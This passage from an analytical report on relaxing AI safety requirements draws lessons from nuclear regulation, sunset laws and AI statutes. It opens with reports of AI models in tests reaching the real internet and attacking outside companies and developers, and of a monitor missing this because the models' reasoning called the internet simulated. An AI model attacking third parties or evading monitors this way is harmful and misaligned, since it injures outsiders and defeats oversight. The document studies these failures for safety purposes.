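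The monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on the model's written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning from the monitor, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. But the monitor caught the internal research model's incident only because that model's written reasoning identified the harm. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would have caught all three incidents.

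Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. It built them after the incidents, so the next incident will be a fairer test of them than the past ones.

### What counts as one precursor

In July 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material for an independent investigation by METR, and found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

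Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The missed incident shows that a count of precursors depends on where people look. The first search was large but didn't cover the transcripts containing that incident. The wider search did, but it could still have missed other incidents in the transcripts it covered. A search that overlooked half of all such incidents would still find all four known ones one time in 16. The people who designed the wider search also knew what those four looked like, so finding them again is weaker evidence that it would catch others.

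A useful failure rate would divide incidents by demands, meaning runs in which the model could reach real systems and had something to gain by attacking them, but nobody has published the number of demands. Dividing by all transcripts gives about one in 23,500 for Anthropic (six in 141,000) and about one in 12 for UK AISI (10 in 122). These rates aren't a useful substitute, because most of Anthropic's transcripts probably never gave the model a reason to attack an outsider.

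Even the UK total could be counted as one, ten or nineteen precursors. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent also left messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so some of the runs were not independent. But iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently found the same way of exposing their attack tools to the internet. An analyst might count runs, allowing for the links between them, to estimate how often a model misbehaves, but it makes more sense to test a safety measure by counting the times it had to act.

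Some incidents are never counted. According to Forkast, two of the three organisations affected by the incidents Anthropic first disclosed did not notice anything until Anthropic told them. Those two cases would have gone unrecorded if the incidents had been caused by an attacker who did not disclose them. Better detection can also raise the number of recorded precursors while the danger falls, so a developer should record how hard it searched as well as what it found.

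The nuclear programme reduces the problem of small numbers by pooling incidents across plants. The National Academy of Engineering notes that the programme's main purpose is to assess the risk from all operating plants together, not from individual ones. AI developers and evaluators could pool their incidents too, but they would first need a common definition of an incident. For example, UK AISI's headline figure counts actions, while Anthropic counts incidents, one of which included four separate runs.

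### Hindsight, and measures that held once

The software developer Simon Willison called the agents' behaviour in the UK test "entirely unsurprising", given that they had internet access and no cyber classifiers. Yet UK AISI says both conditions had been common practice in such tests, and five of the seven models tested caused no trouble under them. A warning that seems obvious after an incident may have been one of many beforehand. A developer can guard against hindsight by writing down, before a test, which failures it expects and how likely it thinks each is.

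The first explanation of an incident can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. In September, after replaying the transcripts, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs. A company that stopped at the July explanation would have fixed the network settings without changing the training.

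Hindsight can also make a measure that worked look more reliable than the evidence shows. The maintainer's refusal is one success in one trial, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a reviewer who would accept such code 95% of the time. To show at the same confidence that reviewers accept it less than one time in ten, researchers would need 29 refusals in a row from reviewers like those whom attackers would target. An analyst using the NRC's method would still assign the reviewer the usual chance of failure, even though the reviewer refused the code in this case.

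In one incident that Anthropic replayed, the internal research model broke into a real company's system, recognised the company's name and stopped. This restraint was probably luck, although it looked like the result of safety training. When Anthropic replayed the model from that point for up to ten actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of replays, though it might have stopped later in the others.

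Nuclear analysts reached a similar judgement about the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where workers prevented core damage with improvised repairs. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* points out that no rule required the warehouse to stock the spare parts they used, and that a single mistake could have used up the little time they had. In 1982 the NRC estimated a 39% chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment.

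## Deciding which requirements to relax: the nuclear procedure

Fault trees, tests and incident records can suggest that a safety requirement does little, but somebody still has to decide whether to relax it. The most developed legal procedure for that decision is 10 CFR 50.69, a 2004 US nuclear rule titled *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*. Plants can choose whether to use it.

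The rule corrects an old way of labelling equipment. US regulators chose a fixed set of accidents that every plant had to withstand, and labelled the equipment needed to withstand them "safety-related". Plants had to give this equipment special treatment, such as additional tests, documents, staff qualifications and independent oversight. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004), the notice that introduced the rule, explains that many of these requirements replaced direct tests because such tests could not show that a part would work in a real accident. AI developers often rely on documents and reviews for the same reason.

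The rule keeps each part's old label but also classifies the part by whether it matters much to the plant's actual risk. Combining the two classifications gives four categories, called risk-informed safety classes (RISC).

| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant** | RISC-1: keeps its special requirements | RISC-2: the plant must make sure it performs as well as the risk model assumes |
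| **Low significance** | RISC-3: most special requirements fall away | RISC-4: any special requirements on the rule's list fall away |

For a RISC-3 part, the plant no longer has to follow the NRC's quality assurance programme, standard test schedules, or prescribed methods for proving that equipment can survive earthquakes and harsh conditions. Several requirements to report failures also no longer apply, and some small valves no longer need leak tests. The plant must still inspect, test and repair the part, and have "reasonable confidence" that it would work in an accident, but the plant can choose how to meet these requirements.

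The rule does not let a plant remove the part, so a plant that classifies a valve wrongly may end up with a less reliable valve but will still have one. An AI company that drops a classifier takes a much bigger step. A closer equivalent would be to keep the classifier but test it twice a year instead of every month, or to stop requiring a second signature on the test report.

### How a plant sorts its parts

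A plant has to sort whole systems, because one part may serve several functions. The Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline describes the process, which comes down to six steps:

1. **Build a risk model.** It must at least cover accidents that start inside the plant at full power, and other specialists must review it against a standard that the NRC endorses.
2. **Score the parts.** Analysts use the importance measures described earlier, and score internal faults, fires, earthquakes, other outside hazards and shutdown periods separately. If the plant has no full model of its fire risk, it must rate every part that keeps that risk low as significant.
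3. **Check defence in depth.** Engineers assume that a low-scoring part and all identical low-scoring parts in the system have failed. Other equipment must still be able to perform the key safety functions.
4. **Run a joint sensitivity study.** Analysts make all the low-scoring parts less reliable at once and recalculate the plant's risk.
5. **Ask an expert panel.** It normally has at least five members, who between them know the plant's operation, design, systems, safety analysis and risk model. They can raise a part's rating, but they cannot lower a high rating that comes from the internal-events model or the depth check. A simple majority is enough for a decision.
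6. **Keep watching.** The plant reviews its ratings at least once every two refuelling outages. The relaxation has no expiry date, but the plant has to adjust it if parts perform worse than the model assumed.

The joint sensitivity study deals with uncertainty about how much less reliable a part becomes without special treatment. Nobody had established this when the NRC consulted on the rule. Some commenters said ordinary commercial parts fail about as often as safety-related ones, while others said experience showed the opposite. The NRC refused to draw a broad conclusion from the one study that supporters cited, which it had not reviewed. Under the procedure, plants instead assume that reliability gets much worse and check whether they could tolerate that. The guideline suggests multiplying the failure chances of all the low-rated parts by three to five.

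As with removals, weakening several parts together matters most when they back each other up. If two independent pumps each become three times as likely to fail, the chance that both fail rises ninefold.

The multiplier also has to be large enough for the plant's monitoring to detect a change of that size. Suppose a plant expects four failures a year among its downgraded valves. If the valves failed three times as often, it would expect 12. An alarm set at nine failures would go off by chance in about one year in 47, and would detect the deterioration within a year about 85% of the time. With only a few valves, detection might take many years.

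In the imaginary AI service, vetting and the outbound data limit are the only useful measures whose risk achievement worth is below the nuclear cut-off of 2. If both failure rates tripled, the data limit would fail 30% of the time, and vetting, which already fails half the time, would always fail. The yearly risk would rise from 0.013 to 0.027 disasters.

A multiplier of three suits nuclear parts that rarely fail, but it is too crude for vetting. The developer could instead ask how much worse each measure might get before anyone noticed. If vetting failed 60% of the time and the data limit failed 15% of the time, the yearly risk would be about 0.016, a rise of just over a fifth.

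### How much added risk the NRC accepts

The plant's operator compares the joint study's result with limits in the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174. The main limits are on the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core.

| Added chance of core damage per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
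| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, even if the plant has not calculated its total risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter. All of these figures are approximate, and a request gets closer scrutiny as it approaches a limit. The joint study covers every system the plant has sorted so far, so the plant cannot get around the limits by splitting a large relaxation into many small ones.

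The NRC considered, in principle, letting plants drop any measure that went beyond the legal minimum and either hardly reduced risk or cost more than it was worth. It chose instead to allow only small increases in risk, because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. Both reasons apply more strongly to AI.

An AI developer could not copy the NRC's numbers directly. The imaginary service's yearly risk of 0.013 is 130 times the NRC's 1 in 10,000. Of the service's six useful measures, removing the outbound data limit would add the least risk, but it would still add 0.009 disasters a year, 900 times the largest increase the NRC would normally consider. Under the guide, a developer facing that much risk would look for ways to reduce the total, not for measures to drop. The developer could still adopt the principle of allowing only small increases,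 and only when the total is already acceptable, but somebody would first have to decide what total is acceptable.

### The South Texas Project

The rule grew out of a trial at the South Texas Project, a two-reactor nuclear plant. In March 1996, the plant asked the NRC for permission to apply less quality assurance to safety-related parts that contributed little to the plant's risk. The NRC agreed in November 1997, and the plant began sorting its systems in February 1998. By April, staff had realised that the permission was not working as they had hoped.

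A replacement for an unimportant part needed less quality assurance, but other rules still required it to meet standards for earthquakes, harsh conditions and pressure equipment. Relaxing one requirement therefore saved much less than the plant had expected. An AI company could have the same problem if it cancelled an internal report that a customer's contract and a state law also required. To find out what relaxing a requirement would save, the company has to check which other rules require the same work.

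In July 1999 the plant asked for exemptions from many of the rules at once. The NRC granted most of them in August 2001, more than five years after the plant's first request. But it refused to let the plant omit its quality assurance programme from its safety report, or stop submitting certain changes to that programme for approval (NRC, 2001). It also required the plant to get approval for any change that would make its sorting method worse at finding important parts.

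George Apostolakis, who chaired the committee that advises the NRC on reactor safety, warned that the South Texas application might not be a good template because so much depended on the individual plant. The NRC still wrote a general rule. Its *Regulatory Analysis for §50.69* calls the South Texas exemption a "proof-of-concept". It argues that separate exemptions would be more efficient if only a few plants were interested, but that a rule is better for many plants and also lets everyone affected comment.

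By March 2004 the plant had sorted 66,058 components, according to the South Texas Project's *Exemption from Certain Special Treatment Requirements* (2004).

| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
|---|---|---|
| **Significant** | 3,971 | 456 |
| **Low significance** | 13,755 | 47,876 |

About 78% of the safety-related components were of low significance. The plant also found 456 significant components among those never labeled safety-related, about 1% of that group. An AI company might similarly discover, for example, that no policy mentions the setting that switches the classifier on, although the classifier does nothing without it.

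Staff withdrew their ratings for instrument cabinets because the cabinets might contain parts that were missing from the list because they had no tags. Most later changes in ratings came from changes to the risk model, not from parts performing badly. The plant created a buffer zone for parts just below the cut-offs, including those with a risk achievement worth between 1.8 and 2. Vetting on the imaginary service has a risk achievement worth of 1.9, so it would fall in this zone.

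Savings came slowly too. The plant had to use up its stock of safety-related spares before it could buy cheaper ones. Some suppliers refused to sell commercial versions or charged the same price for them, and some departments had trouble adjusting to the new approach.

### What plants have learned since

The South Texas Project reported no increase in failures after it began testing some parts less often, and no adverse trends among the industrial parts it had installed. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the plant was judging its own programme only two years after starting it, and long outages had interrupted the work.

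Testing less often also produces less data. The plant could take 251 valves out of its standard test programme. Even if each had passed one test, their failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2% by the 3/*n* rule.

Relaxing a requirement can remove evidence in another way. When the NRC consulted on the rule, some commenters said existing schemes for sharing failure data were good enough. The NRC pointed out that some of those schemes would no longer cover RISC-3 parts under the new rule. An AI company would lose evidence in the same way if it downgraded a measure and stopped logging that measure's failures. It should keep logging them at least until it knows whether the relaxation was safe.

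Many plants have since applied to use the rule. The NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2025) counts applications for 70 reactors since 2014. By March 2025, the agency had approved 63 and was reviewing the other seven. The approvals do not show how many parts each plant has downgraded or how well those parts have worked.

The NRC now plans to rely on risk calculations more widely. Its proposed rule *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would offer simpler quality assurance criteria graded by risk. It would also let plant operators use calculated risk to show that a change to a plant only minimally increases the likelihood of accidents or malfunctions. The agency estimates that the whole package would save it and the industry a net $1.86 billion.

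A second proposal would grade earthquake requirements by risk and reduce routine reporting (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Neither proposal was final by late October, when the NRC completed its first major change to reactor rules under the executive order that prompted them. That change concerns the use of data from government reactor projects, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026).

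### Dangers without a probability

A procedure based on calculation may neglect dangers whose probabilities nobody can calculate. Doorn and Hansson warned in 2011 of a "one-sided focus on those dangers that can be assigned meaningful probabilities", in a passage that Kee and Johnson (2016) quote in *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications*. They thought the problem was even worse for security threats, which makes it especially relevant to AI, where many of the measures guard against deliberate attacks. They still considered risk calculations indispensable for setting priorities.

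The nuclear procedure has two defences against this problem. The first is the depth check, which covers what would be left if certain parts failed, however unlikely that is. The second is the panel, which can raise a part's rating because of operating experience that the model leaves out. The panel generally cannot overrule a high rating, so its judgement mostly favours caution. The NRC says it keeps defence in depth because some uncertainty is impossible to quantify.

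This answers part of the objection, but a panel can keep a requirement in place only for an unmodelled danger it knows about, not for one nobody has thought of. The depth check is also based on known ways for a reactor to fail. The panel's members normally work for the plant, which saves money when they agree to a low rating. On an AI panel, at least some members should have nothing to gain from the savings.

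The objection also helps explain why the rule leaves the equipment in place. If the model omits a danger, equipment that is still installed may protect against it, even with fewer checks.

### What an AI developer could copy

Some of the steps need little data, and a developer could adopt them now.

| Nuclear step | What an AI developer could do now | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed risk model | Ask outsiders to criticise its fault tree | An agreed standard for the review, and reliable attack rates |
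| Importance measures | Rank measures on the same path if their failure rates are far apart | Figures for comparing misuse with theft |
| Depth check | Assume that a measure and everything similar have failed, and see what is left | Little, since the check needs no probabilities |
| Expert panel | Let the panel raise ratings but not lower them | Little, apart from independent members |
| Joint sensitivity study | Weaken all the candidates together, both in the fault tree and in a red-team exercise | Evidence of how much a neglected measure deteriorates |
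| Monitoring | Repeat simulated attacks on a fixed schedule | Enough real attacks |

The depth check can separate measures that have similar scores. Suppose the developer requires at least two different measures to remain on every path when one fails. Refusal training, the classifier and account monitoring all remain if vetting fails, so vetting passes the check and is still a candidate for relaxation. Only access control protects the weights if the outbound data limit fails, so the data limit must keep its full requirements. Ranked by risk achievement worth alone, the data limit (1.7) would have been a better candidate for relaxation than vetting (1.9).

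The nuclear procedure's monitoring is much harder to copy. A plant with hundreds of similar valves can count their failures. On the imaginary service, only 0.03 attacks a year, or about one every 33 years, get past the first three misuse measures and reach the account monitoring, so the developer would have to rely on simulated attacks.

Kee and Johnson put the cost of maintaining a risk model at about $1 million a year for a site with two reactors. They argue that owners have little reason to do more than the law requires unless the model saves them money elsewhere. An AI company that wants to relax its requirements has a similar incentive to build a model, but it also has an incentive to build one that supports relaxing them. That is a good reason to have outsiders review the model before anyone sees which measures it rates as unimportant.

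### What a measure is worth in money

If a disaster has a known cost, a developer can calculate how much it should be willing to pay for a measure:

break-even cost per year = disasters the measure prevents per year × loss from one disaster

Removing vetting from the imaginary service adds 0.012 disasters a year. If each disaster costs $10 billion, vetting is worth keeping as long as it costs less than $120 million a year, including legitimate users' time and any business lost. If two million people a year apply for accounts, vetting breaks even at $60 per applicant.

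| Measure removed | Added disasters a year | Break-even cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Annual compliance declaration | 0 | $0 |
| Outbound data limit | 0.009 | $90 million |
| Vetting | 0.012 | $120 million |
| Account monitoring | 0.018 | $180 million |
| Refusal training | 0.028 | $280 million |

Each of these figures assumes that only one measure is removed. The break-even costs of vetting, monitoring and refusal training add up to $580 million, so a manager who dropped all three because each cost slightly more than its break-even figure would save about that much. But removing all three would add 0.188 disasters a year, an expected loss of $1.88 billion.

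The figures also assume that the measures fail independently. If two measures tend to fail together, a third that fails independently is more valuable. For example, if refusal training fails whenever the classifier does, removing vetting adds 0.04 disasters a year instead of 0.012, and the break-even cost of vetting rises to $400 million.

The loss is often the most uncertain number. Suppose 90% of disasters cost $10 billion, 9% cost $100 billion, 0.9% cost $1 trillion, and so on, with each size ten times larger and ten times rarer than the one before. Each size then adds $9 billion to the average loss and $108 million a year to the break-even cost of vetting. If there is no largest disaster, the average has no limit, and the calculated break-even cost depends on the largest loss the analyst includes.

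Treating the loss as infinite would make any measure that prevented even one disaster in a trillion years worth any amount of money. The classifier and the weakest useful precaution would have the same infinite value, so the calculation could not show which to pay for first.

A company that counts only its own losses makes the opposite error and undervalues vetting. A company worth $5 billion cannot lose much more than that, however much damage it does to others, so it would pay at most $60 million a year for vetting. If a disaster would cost society $10 billion, that vetting is worth $120 million a year.

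Regulators can avoid putting a price on the disaster by setting a ceiling on its probability. The NRC derives its limits from the goal that nuclear plants add no more than 0.1% to the other risks the public faces. Suppose the imaginary service had a ceiling of 0.035 disasters a year. It could drop either vetting, which would bring the risk to 0.025, or monitoring, which would bring it to 0.031. It could not drop both, because the risk would then be 0.061. If monitoring cost $90 million a year and vetting $30 million, dropping monitoring would save more.

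That comparison doesn't need a figure for the loss, but choosing the ceiling still requires judging how bad the disaster would be. A company that would bear only part of the loss should not make that judgement alone.

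## Laws that expire or must be reviewed

Under the nuclear procedure, a requirement stays as it is until a plant asks to relax it. Legislators can instead name a date or an event at which someone must reconsider a rule. The four main ways of doing this differ in what happens if nobody acts.

| Provision | How it works | If nobody acts | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sunset clause | The law ends on a set date, and keeping it takes a new law | The rule ends | Supporters, to the legislature |
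| Conditional sunset | The rule ends on a set date unless an agency decides to extend it | The rule ends | Supporters, to the agency |
| Duty to review | Officials must report on the rule by a set date | The rule stays | Whoever wants a change |
| Triggered review | An event, such as a new AI capability, starts the review | The rule stays | Whoever thinks the event has happened, then whoever wants a change |

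When people disagree about a rule, whether it survives often depends on the default. Suppose two chambers and a president must all agree before a law can pass, each is 80% likely to support a useful safety rule, and they decide independently. All three will support it only 51% of the time, so a fixed sunset would end the rule about half the time. Under a duty to review, the rule would end only if all three opposed it, which would happen less than 1% of the time. But a duty to review also makes useless rules harder to remove. If each of the three is 80% likely to oppose such a rule, it would still stay in force about half the time.

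A conditional sunset needs only one agency's decision, so deadlock is less of a problem, but the outcome depends more on who leads the agency. Triggers suit measures whose value depends on what AI systems can do. For example, a rule requiring a review of internet access whenever a model reached a set level of hacking skill might have led the UK AI Security Institute to reconsider that access before the July 2026 incident, provided somebody was measuring that skill.

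### Sunset reviews in the US states

The Alien and Sedition Acts of 1798 included an expiry date, according to the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. Regular sunset reviews began in Colorado in 1976. *Legislative Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Woodard and Howe, 1989) explains that Colorado's law gives each regulatory agency its own end date, and that the agency closes unless legislators pass a new law to keep it. Before they decide, a state office reviews the agency and recommends what to do. An agency that loses its authority has a year to wind up its affairs.

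The idea spread quickly. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) counts 36 states with some kind of sunset law by 1982. It describes their experience as mixed, and notes that some states repealed their laws and others changed them substantially.

Workload is a difficulty because every expiring rule needs a review, even if nobody doubts the rule. If a state has 50 rules expiring in a year and enough staff to study five of them properly, it has to renew or drop the other 45 without much thought. The political scientist J. W. Drury, quoted by the Mercatus Center, considered the federal government too large and complex for widespread use of sunsets. Reviews also cost money, and under *Cost of reports* in the Colorado Revised Statutes, the reviewing department charges other departments for reviewing their programmes.

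State reviewers mostly look at records of past activity. Maryland's reviewers must examine complaints against an agency, its licensing and enforcement work, and six years of its income and spending, according to the Education Commission of the States' *State Information Request State Legislative Sunset Review Provisions*. When Colorado's reviewers consider whether an occupation needs regulation, they ask, among other things, whether the lack of regulation is harming the public, according to slides by Tobias, one of the reviewers.

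Those questions make sense for occupations such as plumbing, where complaints will arrive within months if unlicensed plumbers flood houses. The questions are much less useful for a rule against an attack that happens once in several decades, because there would be no complaints to count.

### The end of the shoe rule

In 2006, the US Transportation Security Administration began requiring air passengers to take off their shoes for screening, because in late 2001 Richard Reid had tried to blow up a flight from Paris to Miami with explosives in his shoe. Kristi Noem, then head of the Department of Homeland Security, ended the requirement at all US airports on 8 July 2025.

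Fortune (2025) reported that the decision to end mandatory shoe removal followed a pilot programme. According to DHS, the pilot showed that the TSA had the equipment to keep passengers safe with their shoes on. *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening* (Ali, 2025) reported that Noem also said DHS had evaluated the equipment at each airport. DHS did not announce a new shoe check to replace the old one. It relied on the scanners and existing security measures, such as identity checks and the vetting of passengers' names before they fly.

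The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, then sent undercover testers through checkpoints with simulated weapons and explosives. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that the tests raised doubts that the technology could detect threats hidden in shoes. According to a letter from Senator Tammy Duckworth published by Capitol Releases, the testers reportedly found that some full-body scanners could not scan shoes.

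DHS classified a key finding as top secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Noem told Congress that DHS had carried out all of the inspector general's recommendations, but the inspector general wrote in March 2026 that he had received no evidence of this. In April, Duckworth became the first lawmaker to demand that the TSA bring back the shoe rule, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*.

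The tests do not prove that the shoe rule was worth its cost. Suppose it delayed 600 million passengers a year by half a minute each. That is five million hours a year, or $200 million at $40 an hour. If a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage, the rule was worth its cost only if it prevented at least one attack every 50 years on average.

Nineteen years without a shoe bomb is not enough to establish whether the shoe-removal rule prevented attacks. Suppose it prevented an average of one attack every 50 years. Even without the rule, the chance of no attacks in those 19 years would have been about two in three. A year or two without an attack since July 2025 is even weaker evidence. The undercover tests are much more informative, and DHS could have run them before it dropped the rule.

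### Expiry dates for US energy rules

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14270, *Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting to Unleash American Energy*, which was meant to put conditional sunsets on a large part of US energy regulation at once. It requires agencies to give existing energy rules an expiry date one year ahead. Before that date, the agency must ask the public about the rule's costs and benefits. It can then extend the rule any number of times, by up to five years each time.

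New rules must also expire within five years, but the White House budget director can exempt a rule that reduces regulation overall. Officials may therefore have to defend a new protection every five years, while a new rule that loosens regulation can stay in place without review.

The order's main argument is that federal regulations have grown to nearly 200,000 pages and that "serious reexamination seldom occurs". The research on safety clutter supports this point. The law firm McCarter & English objected in *New Executive Order Seeks to Sunset Key Energy Regulations* that uncertainty about the rules could discourage investment. A company planning a power plant that will run for 40 years would not know which rules will apply in year six.

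Agencies have applied the order narrowly. The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) explains that the vast majority of the nuclear regulator's rules fall outside the order, for instance because the law requires them or because they are part of the licensing system. Most of the rules the NRC did choose were unused or duplicated others. They included two hearing procedures that nobody had used, a way of reviewing sites early that was last used in the 1970s, and several copies of the same record-keeping requirement. These rules will lapse on 8 January 2027 unless the NRC extends them.

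The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity and gas, announced that it had picked 53 regulations to lapse. One outdated requirement concerned notices on floppy disks, according to Crowell & Moring's *FERC Sunsets 53 Administrative Regulations*. FERC took one regulation off the list after an objection, and the other 52 were due to lapse on 5 December 2026 unless it extended them. The Energy Department withdrew its own sunset rule in 2026 and started again with an ordinary public consultation, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*.

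For most of these rules, lack of use is good evidence that nobody needs them. The parties could have chosen the fast hearing procedure in every suitable case, and they never did. But a safeguard against a rare attack may never have had a chance to be used.

### The aircraft rule

One rule on the NRC's list does guard against a rare attack. Since 2009, designers of new reactors have had to assess what would happen if somebody deliberately flew a large airliner into the plant, and to include features that limit the damage. Six of the 15 public submissions on the sunset plan raised serious objections to ending this rule, and in January 2026 the NRC took it off the list. In April, after considering the objections, the NRC still set the rule to expire on 8 April 2027.

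The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) gives the reasons. In 2009 the agency calculated the rule's costs but did not quantify its benefits. It now expects the costs to outweigh the benefits, partly because far more companies are applying to build reactors than it had assumed. Many of the new designs are small and may lack the strong containment buildings of large reactors, so protecting them against aircraft would cost more. The NRC adds that tighter airport security and hardened cockpits have made an aircraft attack much less likely, and that another rule requires plants to prepare for large fires and explosions.

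The first two reasons apply to the benefits as well as the costs. More applicants raise both the total cost and the number of reactors that the rule protects. A reactor without a strong containment costs more to protect because an airliner could damage it more. The NRC replies that these reactors have less potential to spread radioactive material and occupy smaller sites, which at least partly offsets the weaker protection. It has not yet estimated the size of any of these effects.

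Objectors also pointed out that the rule on fires and explosions covers the response to an impact, while the aircraft rule changes the plant's design beforehand. The NRC agreed that the two have "slightly different objectives". In a fault tree, they would be two layers of protection, and ending one would leave the plant relying more on the other.

The NRC has promised a full cost-benefit analysis, and a public consultation on it, before it removes the rule. But the rule as adopted ends on 8 April 2027 unless the NRC extends it, so it could lapse before the analysis is finished.

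### Radiation rules

A second order, Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives deadlines of nine months for the proposals and 18 months for the final rules, which were therefore due by 23 November 2026.

The order also told the NRC to reconsider how it protects people from low doses of radiation. US rules set maximum doses, and for about 50 years they have also required nuclear plants, hospitals and laboratories to keep doses below those limits "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, in which any additional dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer.

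In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA and keep the dose limits. Plants would follow a "graded approach", with stricter precautions as doses get closer to the limits. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that companies mainly complained that "reasonable" is subjective and had led to requirements that safety did not justify. The NRC considered defining the word more clearly but thought this would probably not end the disputes.

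Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, said the change removes ambiguity without lowering the standard of safety (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). He does not expect major changes at existing large reactors. If he is right, ALARA now does little to reduce doses at those plants, because their other practices would keep doses low without it. Critics worry that workers and people who live near nuclear facilities will receive higher doses.

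The scientific evidence partly supports the critics. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes that two large studies of radiation workers have so far found that some cancer risks rise in a straight line with dose, even at low doses. Nobody has established a dose below which the risk is zero. The NRC itself rejected petitions to remove ALARA in 2021.

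ASNT, the professional society for non-destructive testing, reports that the NRC also concluded that ALARA adds costs "without measurable safety improvements". That is a weak argument, because an improvement at these doses would be almost impossible to measure. Suppose ending ALARA adds 10 millisieverts to each worker's lifetime dose, a fifth of what US rules allow in a single year. At a commonly used estimate of 5% additional risk of fatal cancer per sievert, this raises a lifetime risk of about 20% by 0.05 percentage points. Detecting that rise would take about ten million workers in each group, by the formula used earlier for the account monitoring. Yet if a million workers received the additional dose, about 500 would die of it, or none if there is a safe threshold.

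The NRC said in March 2026 that it would meet the November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By September it had postponed the final radiation rule to 17 February 2027 and more than a dozen other rules to dates after the deadline, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). It did finish some smaller changes in the autumn, including shorter deadlines for licence disputes.

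### Review provisions in AI law

The main AI laws have review requirements instead of sunset clauses. The EU's Code of Practice, listed in the table, is a voluntary document that developers of general-purpose models can follow to show they comply with the EU AI Act.

| Law or code | Who reviews what, and when | What the reviewer must consider |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission reconsiders the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. It must report on the whole Act by August 2029, then every four years. | How enforcement is organised. Related reports from 2028 cover regulators' resources, penalties, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market. |
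| EU Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models reassess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to doubt them. | Whether the framework is adequate and whether staff follow it. Serious incidents, near misses and weakening safeguards can all trigger an early review. |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers review their frameworks every year. From 2027 a state department also advises each year on which developers the law should cover. | For the state's review: thresholds in other laws, the views of interested groups, and how easily a company can tell whether it is covered. The law leaves the evidence for a company's own review largely to the company. |
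| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers review their frameworks every year. | Largely left to the company. |

None of these reviews has to establish what would happen without a particular requirement. The Commission could produce a thorough report on fines and staffing without finding out whether any safeguard prevents disasters. The Code of Practice comes closest to requiring this, because it treats near misses and failing safeguards as reasons for another review.

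SB 53 puts some of the burden of justification on developers that remove a protection. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public can then see which protection was removed and why, although the company does not need anyone's permission to remove it.

The EU AI Act also gives the Commission the power to amend certain parts of the Act for five years from August 2024. That power then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, which reverses the default of an ordinary sunset clause. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has an ordinary sunset. It would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI systems and end it after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

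### Why a quiet period favours repeal

Suppose a law requires the imaginary AI service to monitor accounts, and the requirement comes up for renewal after five years without a disaster. Reviewers could explain the lack of a disaster in three ways, shown here with the yearly risk from the fault tree.

| What is true | Disasters a year | Chance of five quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks the service | 0 | 100% |
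| Attackers come, and the monitoring works as estimated | 0.013 | 94% |
| Attackers come, and the monitoring does nothing | 0.031 | 86% |

These chances are so similar that the quiet period hardly helps to choose between the explanations. Reviewers who are sure that attackers exist, and who began by giving the monitoring a 50% chance of working, should raise that estimate only to 52%. Reviewers who ask only what harm has occurred would find none and might recommend repeal. If the rule were repealed, five more quiet years would be 86% likely and would seem to prove them right.

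Each review of a useful rule is another chance to end it by mistake. If that chance is 10% at each five-yearly review, there is a 41% chance that the rule will be gone within 25 years. Abolishing reviews is not a good answer, because useless rules would then build up.

### What a review could require instead

A law could require reviewers to answer five questions that do not depend on a disaster having happened:

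1. Does the threat still exist? The evidence would be attempted attacks and what current AI systems can do.
2. How often has the measure been needed, and what did it do on those occasions?
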